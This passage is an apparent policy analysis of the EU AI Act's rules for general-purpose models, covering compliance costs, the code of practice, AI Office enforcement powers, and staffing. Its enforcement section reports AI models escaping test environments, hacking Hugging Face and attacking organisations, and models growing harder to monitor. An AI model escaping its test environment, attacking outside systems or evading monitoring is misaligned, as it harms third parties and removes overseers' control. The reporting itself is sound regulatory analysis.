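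The figures do support Marcus's point that a uniform burden weighs more heavily on smaller developers. As a share of total investment, compliance costs about 19 times more at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. The share may be higher still for a start-up, because The Future Society assumed labour costs of €41 million for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Compliance at 10^24 is about 4% of hardware and energy costs alone. The estimate also assumes that developers buy their chips. It puts the whole investment at 10^25 at €234 million, while the European Commission has cited a training cost of tens of millions. For a developer that spent €40 million, the €1.0 million compliance cost would be 2.5% of that spending.

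The final Act spared the lower tier the evaluations and the quality management system, which made up nearly all of the €0.8 million. Technical documentation accounted for only €20,000 to €30,000, a figure that The Future Society took from the Commission's estimate for high-risk systems. Providers also bear the cost of copyright work, which The Future Society did not estimate. Even so, a lower-tier provider probably pays far less than Marcus had reason to fear in 2023.

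Upper-tier providers probably pay more than the estimate suggests. The code requires them to send the AI Office a report before release explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, with test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. The code says this work merits "significant investment of time and resources", but gives no figure. Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for general-purpose models under the final rules. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for high-risk AI systems.

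Industry groups nevertheless consider the burden excessive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the largest technology companies, said the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reports. In January 2026, CCIA Europe (2026) was still calling for "robust and ambitious simplification". The complaint is not very convincing for the largest firms. Soder and Prović note that the code's required safety framework mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, so part of the burden is not new to them. A newcomer to the upper tier has to build the same processes from scratch, which supports Marcus's concern about entrenchment more than the CCIA's general complaint.

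The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed when writing it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Epoch's list is consistent with this, since its 33 models above the compute threshold come from only 12 providers. Soder and Prović see a discrepancy between the 33 models and the chairs' figure, but that figure counts providers. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. If many of those come from new firms, the code will apply to companies it was not designed for.

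Other critics find the duties too weak. Bommasani and colleagues object that the training summary is the only public disclosure specific to general-purpose models, so few people can act on what providers reveal. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts of the code had whistleblower provisions, while the final text refers to an EU directive that probably would not protect employees in the United States. The code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Lawmakers could require more public disclosure and protect whistleblowers without adding much to the burden that worried Marcus. Neither change would cost a small firm much, and whistleblower protection would mostly concern the large American laboratories. So far lawmakers have left the basic duties as they were, and the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no changes to Article 53 from the AI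 omnibus.

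## Can the rules be enforced through the AI Office and the code of practice?

In the July 2023 Bruegel analysis, Marcus warned that the draft duties lacked detail and would depend on later documents. This warning also applies to the final Act. The later documents include harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In their June 2024 Bruegel dataset, Marcus, Zenner and Sekut predicted much secondary legislation, including templates and delegated and implementing acts as well as standards, but they did not repeat his earlier criticism.

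The documents came late, as forecast. The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, its guidelines for providers on 18 July and the template for the training summary on 24 July. The duties started on 2 August, so a company releasing a new model had nine days to adapt to the template, although the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. The standards are taking even longer. In November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to speed up their work on the Act.

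The AI Office was still explaining the code two weeks before enforcement began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026 about "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider might consider deploying an unsafe model because competitors had already done so. The Office said providers could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Whether competition can loosen a company's safety commitments depends partly on this guidance, which is a lot to leave to a meeting.

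Marcus's warning has therefore held up well. But if lawmakers had written a list of tests into the Act when they agreed it in December 2023, that list would be badly out of date by now. The Commission can revise guidelines much faster than Parliament and the Council can amend a law.

### How the code came about and who signed it

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. In autumn 2024 the Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, downstream firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. The code was finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

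Drafting the code reopened disputes about what the Act meant. In March 2025 some of the Act's negotiators protested in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" for upper-tier providers. They insisted that this was never the intention of the political agreement. The final code partly met their objection. It requires every upper-tier provider to assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and to consider fundamental rights when looking for others. This supports Marcus's point about missing detail, because even the Act's negotiators could not be sure that their text would protect what they thought they had agreed.

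The code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet binding duties. They may rely on it until a harmonised standard is available. Following a standard would give them a legal presumption of conformity, which the code does not. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The Commission has said that for signatories it will concentrate on whether they follow the code, and that other providers can expect more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

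About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the initial list. Refusing probably saves a company little work, since it must still meet the same legal duties and also justify its own method of meeting them.

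### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it has given the task to the AI Office. Its powers get stronger in stages:

1. **Information.** The Office can demand documents and answers. Refusing a request is punishable in itself, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can demand access to the model and test it, with outside experts if necessary.
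3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For smaller firms, the €15 million limit is a larger share of turnover, reaching 30% for a start-up with €50 million in sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm would probably pay much less. Even so, the maximum bears more heavily on small providers, whereas Marcus wanted the duties to bear more heavily on large ones.

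These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. In August 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was relying on alerts from independent scientific experts in the meantime. By September 2025, Uuk was reporting concerns about whether OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 complied with the Act, but the AI Office could not yet compel an answer. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. These older models include Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which exceeds the compute threshold.

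The AI Office also receives information from outside. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for downstream providers to report the companies whose models they use. Members of the public can use a complaint tool for AI systems that the Office supervises, but not for the models themselves. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities.

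### The first four months of enforcement

The first serious cases arose before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. It demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also mentioned recalling models in extreme cases, and that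 the Commission had not publicly raised recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies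 as probes loom*). The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these rules yet.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first test of enforcement. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model's release, and both escapes happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. One way to reconcile the two articles is that once a provider has a model on the market, it must also answer for risks from how it developed that model. Whether the Act applies would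 then depend largely on whether the models that escaped were on the EU market at the time or later. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions were available there.

Marcus expected standards and guidelines to clarify what the law left vague, but a guideline cannot overrule an exclusion in the Act itself. Only the EU's courts or lawmakers can settle how far the exclusion extends, so his warning does not quite cover this problem.

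The Commission's pace has also drawn criticism. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament whom Zenner advised, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Voss thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast developments. But four months is not slow by EU standards. The DSA's strictest duties began to apply to the first very large platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December, and fined the company two years later. If the AI Office opens proceedings this winter, it will be about as fast. The more serious worry is that if a decision again takes two years, the models in question may be obsolete by then.

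The complaint about staffing is more convincing. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is only about three people for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above the compute threshold. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews, as summarised by Uuk, found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs. Nair reports that the Office has been recruiting about 40 more contract staff, though these include lawyers and operations staff as well as technologists.

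A shortage of specialists matters because the Act relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check these reports independently, including claims about compute and test results. Without it, the AI Office can confirm that a provider has filed its reports but may struggle to tell whether they are true.

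### Would more centralised enforcement help?

In June 2024, Marcus, Zenner and Sekut favoured more centralised enforcement of digital laws and suggested either something like the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum or a new EU digital enforcement agency. In the British forum, the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance coordinate their work but keep their separate powers. An EU agency would instead take over at least some enforcement itself.

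The dataset lists Marcus's April 2024 paper on the digital single market as the source of the idea of a forum. Its reference list also includes his 2022 paper *Achieving Joined-Up Digital Policy in the EU*, so his interest in the subject seems to predate the rules for general-purpose models. He later moderated a panel for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on gaps in cooperation between digital regulators. The EDPS (2026) was still complaining in January that authorities cooperate law by law, without a central mechanism to connect them. The policy options in CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) include stronger cooperation and a "European system of digital regulators".

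For general-purpose models, the Act already goes further than a forum would, because a single body enforces the rules across the EU. The events of 2026 suggest that centralisation is not enough, since it has not given the AI Office enough specialists and cannot resolve the dispute about testing. A separate agency with its own budget might find it easier to hire. It might also be less exposed to politics than the Commission. According to the same New York Times investigation, the Commission's leaders are weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of stricter regulation. Marcus and his co-authors did not make either argument for an agency in the dataset.

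Better coordination would help most where two laws apply to the same product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, while the models it runs on fall under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. Both teams already belong to the Commission, so placing enforcement in one institution has not been enough to coordinate it.

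The Digital Omnibus on AI centralised enforcement a little further. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes it as clarifying the AI Office's role and expanding its powers. The main change concerns AI systems, since the Commission already had sole responsibility for models. For the transparency rules and the banned practices, the AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while French authorities would supervise a customer-service chatbot that a French start-up built on OpenAI's models. Marcus and his co-authors favoured moving broadly in this direction, but the change gives more work to an office that is already short of staff.

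In 2024 they also urged all the EU institutions to put more effort into Better Regulation, the process by which the EU prepares its laws and checks whether they need changing. In July 2025 Zenner and colleagues wrote that "simplification is not simple!" and accused the Commission of having "totally disregarded" that process in its omnibus on corporate sustainability rules. They found that omnibus largely unconvincing and hoped that later simplification measures would be better planned. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus four months later, and in that case it did at least call for evidence first, about two months before it published the proposal.
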